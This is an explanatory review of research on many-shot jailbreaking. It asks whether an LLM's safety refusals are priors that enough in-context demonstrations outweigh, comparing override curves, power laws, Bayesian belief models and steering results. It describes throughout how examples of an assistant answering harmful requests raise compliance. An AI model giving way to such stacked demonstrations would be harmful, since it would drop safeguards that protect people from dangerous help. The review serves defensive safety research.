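# Whether safety refusals are trained defaults that in-context evidence outweighs like any other prior

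## What would it mean for a refusal to be only a trained default?

A large language model is a neural network that takes in a text prompt and continues it one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Chat assistants such as Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini are language models whose developers have trained them to answer questions and to decline some of them. If someone asks one of these assistants for help building a bomb, it will normally decline politely, which is called a refusal.

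Anthropic's *Many-shot jailbreaking* (2024) reported that a prompt containing many examples of an assistant answering requests it ought to decline can lead a model to answer such a request itself. Examples in a prompt can also lead a model to use a word against its ordinary meaning, or to talk like a narcissist. So perhaps a refusal is just another trained habit, which enough evidence in the prompt can outweigh. Or perhaps safety training produces something different in kind.

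### Where refusals come from

Training has two main phases. In pretraining, the network processes trillions of tokens of web pages, papers and code. An algorithm adjusts its weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, so that it gives a higher probability to the token that came next in the text. The result is a base model, which may answer a question or may follow it with more questions, because exam papers list questions one after another. Post-training then turns the base model into an assistant, often in three steps.

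In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), developers collect prompts paired with good answers and train the model to imitate the answers. This can train refusal directly, since some of the prompts are harmful requests paired with refusals. *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?* (2026) puts explicit refusals at only roughly 0.1% of OpenOrca, a public fine-tuning dataset, but still treats them as direct pressure towards refusing.

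Preference optimisation trains a language model using comparisons between answers. In its older form, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rank several answers to a prompt, a second network (the reward model) learns to predict the rankings, and the language model learns to write answers that the reward model scores highly. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the reward model and trains directly on pairs of answers, one chosen and one rejected, as *OLMo-Detect* (2026) explains. The model comes to favour the chosen answer more strongly than before. For a harmful request, the chosen answer can be a refusal and the rejected one a helpful reply. DPO generates no new answers during training, as the engineers' overview *Large Language Models* (2026) points out, so the model learns only from the existing pairs.

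In reinforcement learning (RL), the model writes its own answers, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. RLHF is one form of RL. A newer form uses verifiable rewards, where a fixed rule scores each answer by checking something definite, such as whether a sum is correct or a program passes its tests.

Any of these steps can teach a model to refuse, and which one contributes most depends on the training recipe. Few developers publish their recipes, but *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) provides both the recipe and the data for a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI. About 110,000 (5%) of the 2.15 million SFT prompts for the ordinary chat version come from safety datasets, as do about 27,000 (10%) of the 260,000 DPO prompts. The RL data for the version that reasons at length before answering cover mathematics, coding, instruction following and general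 chat, with no category for safety.

Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, tested the smaller Olmo 3 models after each stage on SORRY-Bench, a collection of requests that a model ought to refuse. The base model gave unsafe answers 39.0% of the time. The chat version gave them 3.0% of the time after SFT; DPO then raised the rate, and RL lowered it again, to 3.9%. (The base model did not refuse the other 61%. The judge called an answer unsafe only if it gave substantive help, so mere rambling passed as safe.)

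Olmo 3, then, learned to refuse almost entirely through imitation, but other models may not. In *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026) taught three base models to refuse by different methods. One of them, Llama-3.1-8B, gave harmful answers to 65.5% of a set of test prompts before any post-training, 34.3% after SFT, and 1.2% after ORPO, a preference method applied directly to the base model. The ORPO run used a differently built set of prompts, so the large gap between it and SFT is not purely due to method. Pretraining data also affects refusal. In *Similar Models Learn Differently* (2026), six versions of a model that differed in their last stretch of pretraining data refused at similar rates after SFT. Their rates diverged under DPO, and the version with safety data in that last stretch refused significantly more often than four of the other five.

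### How examples in a prompt compete with training

Given the prompt "Japan: yen. Mexico: peso. India:", a capable model continues with "rupee". The prompt contains no instruction to name currencies, but the two examples are enough to establish the task. Without them, "India:" might have led to a capital city or a population figure. This is in-context learning, a change of behaviour in response to examples in the prompt. The model's weights don't change, and the effect doesn't carry over to a new conversation. Each worked example is called a demonstration, or shot.

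The model readily follows the currency examples because it had no strong prior leaning. Demonstrations that conflict with a disposition are a more interesting case. A disposition is what the model tends to do when the prompt contains no evidence for doing otherwise.

The meaning a model gives to a label is one such disposition. A model asked whether a film review is positive or negative normally labels praise "positive". If the examples in its prompt label every favorable review "negative" and every hostile one "positive", the model has to choose between the words' usual meanings and the ones the examples imply. The same conflict can arise with a habitual answer. If every sum in the prompt is one too high, the answer to seven plus five that fits the pattern is thirteen, not twelve.

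Personality works this way as well. In *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025) asked models whether a given statement was something they would say. An ordinary assistant answers no to a statement about doing whatever it takes to get one's way. The demonstrations answered in the persona, or consistent character, of a psychopath, a narcissist or a person who believes that life has no meaning. The in-character answer was yes for half of the questions and no for the rest, so a model could not succeed by repeating one word.

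A refusal follows the same pattern, at least on the surface. The demonstrations show an assistant answering requests that the model would decline, and the prompt ends with another such request. The model can either follow the examples and answer or follow its training and refuse.

Training produces these dispositions in different ways, though. Pretraining text contains many correct sums and many ordinary uses of "negative". An assistant's even temper, like its refusals, comes much more from post-training; Bigelow and colleagues point out that methods such as RLHF suppress even personas that do no particular harm. Personas are therefore probably a closer comparison for refusals than flipped labels are, and a finding that refusals outlast one but not the other would need to be interpreted with this difference in training in mind.

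### Three hypotheses

An override curve shows how likely a model is to behave as the demonstrations in its context do, plotted against the number of demonstrations. An experimenter might give the model one demonstration, then two, four, eight and so on into the hundreds, and record the probability each time. For refusals, this probability is often a compliance rate, the share of harmful test requests that the model does not refuse. The curve's starting point reflects how unlikely the behaviour is with almost no evidence, and its slope is how fast the probability changes as demonstrations are added. The curve may also have a limit that it never passes. The crossover point is the number of demonstrations at which the demonstrated behaviour becomes more likely than the default.

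The equal-default hypothesis holds that a refusal is the same kind of thing as these other dispositions and about as strong. Training leaves the model with a prior, the weight it gives to refusing before it sees any demonstrations, and each demonstration counts as evidence against refusing. Anthropic took a related view in 2024, when it described many-shot jailbreaking as a special case of in-context learning. Bigelow and colleagues have since given the idea a Bayesian form, in which demonstrations shift a model's belief about how it ought to behave. Both accounts describe what kind of thing a refusal is, and neither requires it to be as strong as the other dispositions.

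Refusals may still be the same kind of default as word meanings but differ in strength, which is the unequal-default hypothesis. They could be weaker, because refusals in Olmo 3's chat version rest on something over a hundred thousand safety prompts, while the meaning of a common word rests on trillions of tokens. But developers also deliberately train refusals to withstand people who try to get round them, which nobody does for the word "negative", and this might make refusals stronger. A stronger default could mean that the curve starts lower or that each demonstration counts for less.

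Under both default hypotheses, more refusal training only delays the point at which demonstrations outweigh the refusal, as long as the evidence keeps adding up. Suppose a model is a million times likelier to refuse a certain request than to answer it, and each demonstration doubles the odds of answering. After twenty demonstrations the odds are about even, since 2 to the power of 20 is roughly a million. If further training makes refusing a billion times likelier than answering, the odds become even after about thirty demonstrations instead. In real models, later demonstrations add less than earlier ones (measured curves tend to follow a power law), so the extra training might delay the crossover by hundreds of demonstrations instead of ten.

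Under the separate-gate hypothesis, demonstrations are not evidence on this question. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (Orgad, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes refusal as a gate that safety training builds in front of abilities it leaves intact. If demonstrations are not an input to that gate, they may change what the model would write if it did not refuse, but they do not change whether it refuses.

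Research on models' internal activity gives this some plausibility. Du, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, compared base models with their post-trained versions and found that the pattern separating true statements from false ones was much the same in both, while the pattern associated with refusing had changed. Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, measured a similar contrast in Olmo 3. On a scale where 1 means identical, the model's representations of moral content before and after post-training scored 0.757, while the refusal pattern scored 0.155 against its nearest forerunner in the base model. According to *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (2025), models also encode whether a request is harmful at one place in the prompt and whether to refuse it at another.

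This is suggestive but doesn't establish the separate-gate hypothesis. A new and separate mechanism can still take its input from everything in the prompt, including demonstrations. In GPT-OSS-20B, one of four models that Reblitz-Richardson examined, the model's own written reasoning could lead it to refuse or to comply, so text does affect that gate. A mechanism that is different in kind can also be fragile. In the same study, deleting the refusal pattern from Olmo 3's activity cut its refusal rate from 25% to zero. The separate-gate hypothesis depends on whether demonstrations affect the gate, and only override curves can settle that.

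| Hypothesis | Starting point | Slope | Limit | More training of the same sort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal default | About as low as for comparable personas and labels | About the same | None | Lowers the start, so the crossover comes later |
| Unequal default | Clearly lower or higher | May be shallower or steeper | None | Delays the crossover, perhaps for a long time |
| Separate gate | Very low | Flat, or flat after an early rise | Compliance levels off well short of 100% | May bring the limit down, at best to zero |

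The rows are harder to tell apart in an experiment than in theory. A test that stops at 256 demonstrations, as Anthropic's did, cannot distinguish a very shallow slope from a flat one. Averages can also mislead. If a gate catches nine harmful requests in ten and lets the tenth through, the average compliance curve climbs to 10% and stops there, although no single request behaves like that. The format of refusals provides another test, because when a gate closes, the whole answer should be a stock refusal with no sign of the demonstrations' format. Dai and Patel (2026), in *What Do Safety-Aligned LLMs Learn From Mixed Compliance Demonstrations?*, checked for this by giving the demonstrated answers a fixed opening phrase and counting how often refusals copied it.

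### Why the answer matters

If refusals are defaults, more refusal training of the same sort increases the amount of in-context evidence needed to overcome them. If that much evidence doesn't fit in the longest prompt a model accepts, the default works as well as a fixed boundary for that model. But maximum prompt lengths have grown quickly, so training that was enough for one generation of models may not be enough for the next. Anthropic put the usual maximum at about 4,000 tokens at the start of 2023 and at a million or more for some models by April 2024.

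The other solutions would make models less useful. Capping the length of prompts would prevent the problem entirely, as Anthropic noted, but it would also stop other users from submitting long documents. Making models worse at learning from examples would remove the currency trick and most of what people use demonstrations for. If the separate-gate hypothesis is right, a developer might avoid that tradeoff by training in a limit on compliance that holds at any prompt length, while the model still learns labels, formats and characters from examples as readily as before. Even then, a particular model's training may have failed to create such a limit.

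## How is the pull of demonstrations on a model measured?

Anthropic based its override curves on negative log-likelihood (NLL) rather than the more obvious compliance rate, because NLL registers changes in probability too small for sampling to detect. The compliance rate hardly moves over the first few demonstrations. When Anthropic tested Claude 2.0, a model from 2023, on requests for help with deception, the rate was 0.39% with either one or four demonstrations. That is one answer in 256, too few to show whether the demonstrations were having any effect.

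### Negative log-likelihood

The experimenter takes a question with a fixed reference answer, puts demonstrations in front of it, and measures the probability the model gives that answer. The negative log-likelihood (NLL) is minus the natural logarithm of this probability. It is 0 for a certainty, 0.69 for a probability of one half, 4.6 for one in a hundred and 13.8 for one in a million. If demonstrations raise the probability from one in a million to one in a hundred thousand, the model will still almost never give the answer, but the NLL falls from 13.8 to 11.5. Averaging the NLL over many questions and sets of demonstrations gives one point on the curve.

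For an answer of several tokens, the model gives each token a probability that depends on everything before it. The probability of the whole answer is the product of these probabilities, so its negative log-likelihood (NLL) is the sum of the tokens' NLLs. *Sample-Efficient In-Context Adaptation via Sleep* (2026) also relies mainly on NLL, and says that it gives a smooth signal and is less sensitive than other scores to small differences in formatting.

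### The power law

Anthropic found that the average NLL of an undesired answer falls with the number of demonstrations, n, according to a power law:

NLL = C × n^(−α) + K

K is the level that the NLL approaches as n grows. C is the gap between the NLL and K with one demonstration. The exponent α determines how fast the gap shrinks, since each doubling of n divides it by 2^α. If α is 0.5, quadrupling the number of demonstrations halves the gap.

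Researchers usually plot the law on log-log axes, where equal distances stand for equal ratios. The curve is then a straight line with slope −α if K is zero, but levels off if K is positive.

Suppose K is zero and the target NLL is 1, a probability of about 0.37. With C = 4 and α = 0.5, the NLL reaches 1 at 16 demonstrations, because the square root of 16 is 4. Doubling C to 8 raises the number of demonstrations needed to 64. Keeping C at 4 and halving α to 0.25 raises it to 256.

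| C | α | K | NLL with one demonstration | Demonstrations needed for an NLL of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.5 | 0 | 4 | 16 |
| 8 | 0.5 | 0 | 8 | 64 |
| 4 | 0.25 | 0 | 4 | 256 |
| 8 | 0.25 | 0 | 8 | 4,096 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 2 | 6 | No number is enough |

The number of demonstrations needed is C raised to the power 1/α. Doubling C multiplies that number by 4 when α is 0.5 and by 16 when α is 0.25, and halving α squares it. The prompt length needed therefore depends heavily on whether safety training changes C or α.

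With K = 2, the NLL never drops below 2 at any prompt length. Because the experimenter averages logarithms, this means the geometric mean of the answer's probability never rises above e^(−2), or about 0.14. The compliance rate can still be higher. Suppose a model is nearly certain to give the reference answer to half of the questions and has an NLL of 4 (a probability of 0.018) on the other half. Its average NLL is 2, but its average probability is about 0.51. A floor in the NLL is therefore a different finding from a ceiling on compliance, though both look like a curve going flat.

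The intercept on a log-log plot is at n = 1, where the logarithm of n is 0, so it gives the NLL after one demonstration. Anthropic describes it as a measure of the zero-shot likelihood, meaning the likelihood with no demonstrations, but the formula gives an infinite NLL at n = 0, which can't be right. (Anthropic also tried a modified law that stays finite there.) The difference between zero and one demonstration matters if a single demonstration has a large effect, for instance by establishing the format of the answers. Only a separate measurement at n = 0 gives the strength of the default without demonstrations.

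### The same law on unrelated tasks

Anthropic fitted the power law to three kinds of undesired behaviour: answering harmful requests, answering personality questions as a malevolent character would, and insulting people who had asked something harmless. It then looked for the same pattern in six ordinary question sets:

- LogiQA, on logical reasoning about a passage
- TruthfulQA, on questions that invite common misconceptions
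- Winogrande, on working out what a pronoun refers to
- TriviaQA, on general knowledge
- CommonsenseQA, on everyday reasoning
- CREAK, on whether statements about well-known people and things are true

Power laws described all six. Anthropic took this as some evidence that many-shot jailbreaking relies on the same mechanisms as in-context learning generally.

The comparison is somewhat loose because Anthropic ran the six ordinary tasks on the base model behind Claude 2.0, before any safety training. Most of the tasks, like the currency example, also lack a contrary default. So learning from examples tends to follow this kind of curve whether or not the examples have a default to override.

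Anthropic also offered a simplified mathematical model of why a power law might appear. In this model, the network first condenses each demonstration into a list of numbers at the demonstration's last token. One attention head, a component that takes a weighted average of information from earlier positions in the text, then averages these lists. The demonstrations affect the rest of the network only through that average.

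The average becomes less noisy and settles towards a fixed value as demonstrations are added. The expected squared error of an average of n independent items shrinks as 1/n. Errors in opposite directions cancel in the expected probability of the demonstrated behaviour, leaving a leading-order term proportional to this squared error. The expected probability therefore approaches its limit as 1/n, a power law with an exponent of 1. The NLL does the same as long as the limiting probability isn't zero.

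Anthropic left the testing of this mechanism to later work, and there are reasons to doubt it. The exponent in the simplified model is always 1, but Anthropic measured larger exponents for larger models. In *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*, Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024) argue that the simplified model can't be the real mechanism, because curves that level off at both ends fit real models better than a plain power law, which levels off only at the right. That conclusion seems a little strong given how small the differences in fit are, but nobody appears to have derived the measured exponents from how a network works.

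### Why the curves are hard to compare

Refusals are harder to compare with personas and word meanings because studies measure them in different ways, and only some of the measures have a natural crossover point.

| Measure | Typical use | Value at the crossover point |
|---|---|---|
| NLL of a one-token yes or no | Personas | 0.69, a probability of one half |
| Accuracy against the true labels | Flipped labels | 50%, with two equally common labels |
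| Compliance rate | Refusals | 50% of answers |
| NLL of a whole answer | Harmful answers, insults | No fixed value |
| Average NLL per token | Harmful answers, insults | No fixed value |

The NLL of a whole answer depends heavily on the answer's length. In Anthropic's tests with harmful requests, it stayed between roughly 400 and 560 from 1 demonstration to 64. An NLL of 400 is a probability of about 1 in 10^174. Claude 2.0 still gave harmful answers to between 14% and 37% of the requests at 64 demonstrations, depending on the category. This is possible because the NLL covers only one exact wording, and almost any question can be answered in a vast number of wordings. On the yes/no persona questions, the NLL started at 10 or so and fell far below 1. Those answers are much shorter, so the difference in NLL doesn't show that refusals are fifty times as strong as personas.

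The variety of wordings also affects the floor. Even a model with no tendency to refuse would give any particular long answer a low probability, so a positive K for long answers is not evidence of a barrier to compliance. A positive K for a one-token yes or no would be much more informative.

Dividing by the number of tokens removes part of the problem. If all the answers have the same length, this divides C and K by that length and leaves α unchanged. In *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking*, Ackerman and Panickssery (2025) used the logarithm of the average NLL per token and found the same power law in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta. Judging by their start and end values, their published slopes give the change per doubling of demonstrations, which is a different unit from Anthropic's α, so the two sets of slopes can't be compared directly.

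#### Style and substance

A more serious problem is that the NLL of a long answer can fall for reasons unrelated to refusal. *Sample-Efficient In-Context Adaptation via Sleep* reports that the average loss per token, which is the same quantity as the NLL per token, decreases as the preceding context grows. A model can pick up the vocabulary, tone, typical length and perhaps the use of numbered lists from demonstrations of harmful answers and still refuse.

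In a hypothetical 300-token answer, the opening words, where the model either starts to help or starts to refuse, might contribute 10 to the negative log-likelihood (NLL), and the rest 450. If demonstrations make the style familiar enough to cut 0.2 from each remaining token, the total drops by about 60. The NLL curve then looks like steady progress towards compliance, although the probability that the model starts to help hasn't changed.

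Ackerman and Panickssery have very similar results. In one condition, they modelled a defence in which the service strips out the standard markers of who is speaking. On one set of harmful requests, the log NLL per token fell from about 0.05 to −0.06 as the demonstrations increased to 48, yet two other language models used as judges each rated 99% of the answers appropriate. On a set of insults under the same defence, the log NLL fell less, from 0.37 to 0.29, and stayed higher throughout, but the judges rated only 27% and 46% of the answers appropriate. Ranking the two behaviours by NLL or by slope would therefore put them in the wrong order.

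Arora and colleagues avoided most of the style problem by starting all their harmful reference answers with the same phrase and measuring the probability of that phrase alone. This focuses the measurement on the point where an answer begins to differ from a refusal, but a model that complied in different words would score as if it had refused.

#### Judged answers and accuracy

Compliance rates measure the outcome directly, but they depend on a judge. Anthropic's automatic refusal classifier agreed with human labels on about 98% of 2,000 examples, which is good but leaves rates of 1% or 2% uncertain. The rates of 27% and 46% that Ackerman and Panickssery report for insults come from two judges scoring the same answers. That difference of 19 percentage points is larger than many of the effects researchers want to measure.

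Experiments with flipped labels usually measure accuracy against the true labels. With two equally common labels, random guessing scores 50%, so a fall from 95% to 50% may mean only that the demonstrations have confused the model. A score of 20% means that the model follows the flipped rule 80% of the time. Accuracy below chance therefore indicates an override. Refusals have no equivalent test, because a compliance rate has no chance level. A model with 40% accuracy on flipped labels has passed the crossover point, since it follows the flipped rule 60% of the time, but a model that complies with 40% of harmful requests has not reached it, since it still refuses most of them.

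#### The horizontal axis

*Learning curves in natural and artificial systems* (2026) points out that calling a learning curve exponential or power-law means little without specifying the unit on the horizontal axis. In this field, the unit may be demonstrations or tokens. Anthropic's prompts for harmful requests used nearly 70,000 tokens for about 200 demonstrations, or roughly 350 tokens each, while a yes/no persona question with its answer takes perhaps 30.

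If every demonstration has the same length L, counting tokens instead of demonstrations multiplies C by L^α and leaves α unchanged. With α = 0.5, that is a factor of almost 19 for the harmful requests and between 5 and 6 for the personas. Two behaviours with identical curves per demonstration would therefore have quite different curves per token. Tokens are the better unit for judging whether an override fits into a model's maximum prompt length, but demonstrations are probably better for measuring how much evidence a disposition withstands.

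#### Straight lines

A straight line on log-log axes is also weaker evidence for a power law than it appears. Experiments typically run from one demonstration to a few hundred, a little over two factors of ten. Suppose the NLL falls from 560 to 400 between 1 and 64 demonstrations, about the full range of Anthropic's plot for harmful requests. A power law through both ends has an exponent of just 0.08 and gives an NLL of 473 at 8 demonstrations.

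In a different formula, every doubling of the demonstrations subtracts the same amount from the NLL instead of dividing it by the same factor. This formula gives 480 at 8 demonstrations, about 1.5% away from the power law, a gap that ordinary noise could easily hide. But at two million demonstrations it puts the NLL at zero, which means certainty, while the power law still has it above 170. Data from the first few hundred demonstrations can't reliably show what happens at arbitrary length.

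Arora and colleagues compared four formulas on seven post-trained models. They measured error as the typical size of the misfit divided by the average probability, and the four formulas' average errors lay between 0.160 and 0.168. Most of the differences were not statistically significant. The formulas' errors differed more in small models that the team trained on artificial data. When the team fitted each formula to the first 5% of a curve and used it to predict the rest, the errors ranged from 0.049 to 0.114. Bigelow and colleagues add another candidate, an S-shaped curve for the probability itself, which they derive from a power law of this kind.

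### A shared law and a shared mechanism

Quite different processes can generate power laws. So even if all these problems were solved, and refusals, personas and flipped labels followed the same power law on the same model, that would not show that one mechanism produces all three.

Riechers, Bigelow and colleagues (2025), in *Next-token pretraining implies in-context learning*, demonstrated this with small networks trained on sequences of coin flips. Each sequence came from one coin, drawn from a bag of coins with different biases, so the network had to infer the coin from the flips so far. With only three kinds of coin in the bag, the network's excess loss on a fair coin eventually fell exponentially, which is much faster than a power law. With very many kinds, the average excess loss followed a power law with an exponent of 1, so doubling the number of flips halved it.

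Riechers and colleagues conclude that power laws in context have at least two distinct origins. The second is nested structure, such as brackets inside brackets, which can produce a power law without any uncertainty about where the text came from. Ordinary language has both nested structure and this uncertainty. Even a matching exponent is weak evidence for one cause, because the coins' exponent of 1 also follows from Anthropic's averaging attention head, for a different reason.

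Averaging over questions can also create a power law. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, studied models given many independent attempts at each of a set of problems or harmful requests. For any single item, the negative logarithm of the success rate fell exponentially with the number of attempts, but the negative logarithm of the average success rate over all items usually fell as a power law, because a few very hard items came to dominate it. The exception was Llama 3 8B, where the attempts eventually succeeded on every harmful request. With no very resistant requests left, the negative logarithm of the average fell faster than any power law.

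Their horizontal axis is repeated attempts, so this is only an analogy, but similar arithmetic could apply to demonstrations. If the NLL for each question fell as e^(−rn) after n demonstrations, with the rate r spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average over questions would be almost exactly 1/n once n passed about 5. The average would then follow a power law even though no individual question did. Publishing curves for individual requests alongside the averages would show whether this happens with refusals.

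It isn't clear whether refusals follow the shared curve as closely as other behaviours do or only share its general downward trend. In Arora and colleagues' fits for Llama 3.1 8B, the power law's error was 0.20 on harmful requests and between 0.012 and 0.021 on three persona tests. For the 405-billion-parameter version, it was 0.35 on harmful requests and less than 0.02 on the persona tests. The other three formulas did about as badly on the harmful requests. Some of this gap may be an artefact, because dividing the error by the average probability inflates it when that probability is small, as it tends to be for harmful answers.

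Experiments on the network itself would be more informative than fitting more curves. If disabling one component flattened the curves for both refusals and flipped labels, that would be good evidence of a common mechanism. If it flattened only one of them, the resemblance between the curves would be much weaker evidence of a common mechanism.

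## Can refusals be modelled as prior beliefs that evidence overturns?

If a refusal is a prior, Bayes' rule should describe how demonstrations outweigh it. The two hypotheses would be that the assistant in the text declines harmful requests and that it answers them. Bayes' rule multiplies the odds of one hypothesis against the other by how many times likelier the data are under it. If the odds that the assistant answers start at 1 to 100, and the demonstrations are 20 times likelier under that hypothesis, the odds become 1 to 5.

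### Inferring a concept from examples

Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, argued that language models learn to do something like Bayesian inference during pretraining. When GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, is given "Albert Einstein was German", "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian" and "Marie Curie was", it adds "Polish". Ordinary text seldom contains such a list, but a biography usually goes from a name to a nationality to an occupation, and a model can predict the next words better if it infers that the text is a biography. Xie and colleagues call a hidden property of this kind the document's latent concept. They suggest that the same skill lets a model infer which concept the examples in a prompt share.

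In their mathematical version, the prediction is an average of what each concept predicts, weighted by the concept's probability given the prompt. After n examples, the weight of a wrong concept relative to the right one has changed by a factor of e^(rn), where r is the average log-likelihood ratio per example. This ratio is negative if the wrong concept explains the examples worse. If r is −0.5, the wrong concept's relative weight falls by a factor of about 22,000 over 20 examples.

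The joins between examples complicate this, because no biography goes from "German" straight to "Mahatma Gandhi". Xie and colleagues proved that the model's prediction still converges on the best possible prediction if each example adds more information about the concept than the joins remove. Longer examples help because they contain more natural text per join.

The proof also requires that pretraining covered the demonstrated concept, so that its prior is above zero. Xie and colleagues checked this on small networks trained on artificial text from five concepts. Accuracy rose with the number and length of the examples, but the networks failed to learn from examples of concepts outside the five. The condition probably holds for refusals, since pretraining text includes many examples of people answering dangerous questions. Evidence would be unable to restore that behavior only if its prior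 were exactly zero. Safety training is unlikely to make it zero, because a language model gives every possible token at least a tiny probability.

### The belief model

Bigelow and colleagues turned this idea into a formula for the override curve. They consider two concepts, the demonstrated behaviour and its absence, and track the model's belief in the first. "Belief" here means a probability and does not imply awareness.

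The formula uses log odds, the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p). Log odds of 0 correspond to a probability of one half, and −6 to about 1 in 400. The standard logistic function converts log odds L back into a probability:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−L))

By Bayes' rule, the log odds after the demonstrations equal the log odds before them, called b, plus the evidence from the demonstrations. Bigelow and colleagues assume that each demonstration that contradicts a concept lowers that concept's log likelihood by a fixed amount. All the demonstrations fit the target behaviour and contradict the default, so the evidence for the target grows in proportion to N, the number of demonstrations.

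Real models learn more slowly than that. To allow for this, Bigelow and colleagues borrow the power law from measured override curves and let the nth demonstration contribute A × n^(−α), so that later ones count for less. The sum of N such contributions is roughly A × N^(1−α) / (1 − α). Writing γ for A/(1 − α) gives the belief model:

L = b + γ × N^(1−α)

The crossover point N* is where the log odds reach zero:

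N* = (−b/γ)^(1/(1−α))

Suppose b = −6, γ = 1 and α = 0.5. The log odds are then −6 plus the square root of N. The behaviour has a probability of 0.25% with no demonstrations, 12% with 16, 50% with 36 and 88% with 64. If further training lowers b to −12, the starting odds fall by a factor of about 400, and it takes 144 demonstrations to reach 50%.

| b | γ | α | Probability with no demonstrations | Crossover point N* |
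|---|---|---|---|---|
| −6 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25% | 36 |
| −12 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.0006% | 144 |
| −6 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25% | 144 |
| −6 | 1 | 0 | 0.25% | 6 |
| −6 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.25% | 1,296 |

The equal-default hypothesis predicts similar values of b, γ and α for refusals, personas and flipped labels, while the unequal-default hypothesis allows these values to differ. The separate-gate hypothesis predicts that γ is zero for refusals.

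However, as long as γ is positive and α is below 1, the probability climbs towards 100% from any starting point. Fitting the formula to data under those conditions therefore assumes that the behaviour is a default, and only a bad fit would reveal a gate. If α were above 1, each demonstration would still count against the disposition, but the contributions would shrink so fast that their sum had a finite limit. No number of demonstrations would then overturn a low enough b.

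The belief model has a Bayesian structure, but its rate of learning comes from measurements. Bayes' rule does not imply the discount for later demonstrations, since an ideal observer who treated the demonstrations as independent would have α = 0.

It also departs from the power law it starts from. In the first row of the table, the NLL is 5.0 after one demonstration, 0.69 after 36 and 0.0025 after 144. On log-log axes this curve bends steeply downwards, which a power law never does. The two formulas can agree closely before the crossover and still predict very different refusal rates after it.

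### Steering as a shift of the prior

The belief model also makes a prediction about the network's internal activity. In activation steering, a researcher adds a fixed pattern of numbers, called a direction, to this activity while the model processes a prompt. Researchers can find a direction by recording the activity at one layer (one stage of the network's computation) on two contrasting sets of prompts and subtracting one set's average from the other's. They have found such directions for both refusal and personality.

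Bigelow and colleagues assume that a network represents each concept along a direction of its own, and that the log odds of the concept rise in proportion to the activity along it. Adding the direction with strength m then adds a constant, a × m, to the log odds whatever the prompt contains:

L = a × m + b + γ × N^(1−α)

Steering therefore has the same effect as changing b. With b = −6, γ = 1 and α = 0.5, steering that adds 2 to the log odds moves the crossover from 36 demonstrations to 16, and subtracting 2 moves it to 64.

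The measured curves did shift this way. Bigelow and colleagues fitted a, b, γ and α to Llama-3.1-8B's answers on five personas. Their predictions for steering strengths left out of the fit correlated with the measured probabilities at 0.98 on average. This is good evidence that the effects of steering and demonstrations add on the log-odds scale, at least for personas.

The study by Bigelow and colleagues is weaker evidence about refusals in very long prompts. They held out steering strengths rather than long prompts when fitting their predictive model, so they did not test whether it extrapolates to more demonstrations. They also chose behaviours that they expected a language model to adopt almost completely within 128 demonstrations. That suits a study of the whole curve, but it excludes any disposition that levels off early. They did not test refusals of harmful requests, although they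 present their predictive model as a way to predict many-shot jailbreaking.

Steering is also an imprecise way to adjust a single prior. At large steering strengths, the answers drifted towards 50% yes and 50% no, even after many demonstrations, and steering had no clear effect in one small model, Phi-4-mini. *Stories in Space* (2026), a follow-up that Bigelow also led, found that steering a model towards sadness changed its belief in anger too. A direction for refusal might similarly change several dispositions at once, in which case a shift in the curve would not show that the researcher had isolated the prior for refusing.

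### The Bayesian scaling law

Arora and colleagues derived a different curve from Bayes' rule, without a built-in discount for later demonstrations. Their law also separates two things that the belief model combines, namely how sure the model is about which task it faces and how likely the demonstrated answer is once the task is settled. With two tasks, the probability of the next demonstrated answer after n examples is:

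P = [ρ × p^(En+1) + (1 − ρ) × q^(En+1)] / [ρ × p^(En) + (1 − ρ) × q^(En)]

The prior ρ is the probability of the demonstrated task before any examples. The per-example probabilities p and q say how likely an example is under the demonstrated task and under the default. E is the efficiency, or how many ideal Bayesian updates each example is worth. (Arora and colleagues write it as K, the letter that the power law uses for its floor.)

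Suppose an example has a probability of 0.9 under the demonstrated task and 0.1 under the default, and the efficiency is 1. Each example then multiplies the odds of the demonstrated task by 9. About 3 examples overturn a prior of 1 in 1,000, since 9 to the power of 3 is 729, and about 6 overturn a prior of 1 in a million. With an efficiency of 0.1, overturning these priors takes about 31 and 63 examples.

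Each further thousandfold cut in the prior therefore raises the crossover point by the same number of examples. In the belief model, each cut raises it by more than the last. With the same two priors, γ set so that the first example again multiplies the odds by 9, and α = 0.5, the crossover points are about 10 and 40 examples. Both models are broadly Bayesian, but the belief model predicts that a developer gets more protection from lowering the prior further, and the difference between the two predictions widens as the prior falls.

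The Bayesian law can also level off below 100%. As the model's posterior probability for the task approaches 1, the probability of the next answer approaches p, which is 0.9 in this example. If p were 0.3, the curve would flatten at 30% even though the evidence had completely outweighed the default, so a plateau alone doesn't establish a separate gate.

#### How well it fits

On the seven post-trained models, the Bayesian law had an average error of 0.163, which was not significantly different from the power law's. Only a logistic curve in the logarithm of n differed significantly from the Bayesian law, and it fitted slightly better.

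The Bayesian law did better on the small networks, which Arora and colleagues trained on the kind of artificial text that Xie and colleagues designed. Its error in predicting the rest of a curve from the first 5% was 0.049, against 0.062 for the power law and 0.081 for the logistic curve. The fitted priors were also roughly equal across the five hidden processes, which matched the mixture in the training text. This suggests that the prior in the formula can reflect what a network actually learned.

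Two things limit what this implies for chat assistants. Each piece of artificial text came from one of five hidden processes, as a Bayesian law assumes, and nobody knows how closely ordinary text resembles that. The law's advantage also depended on simplifying it so that many of its per-example probabilities shared one value. The full version, with a separate value for every pair of processes, had the largest extrapolation error of all, 0.182.

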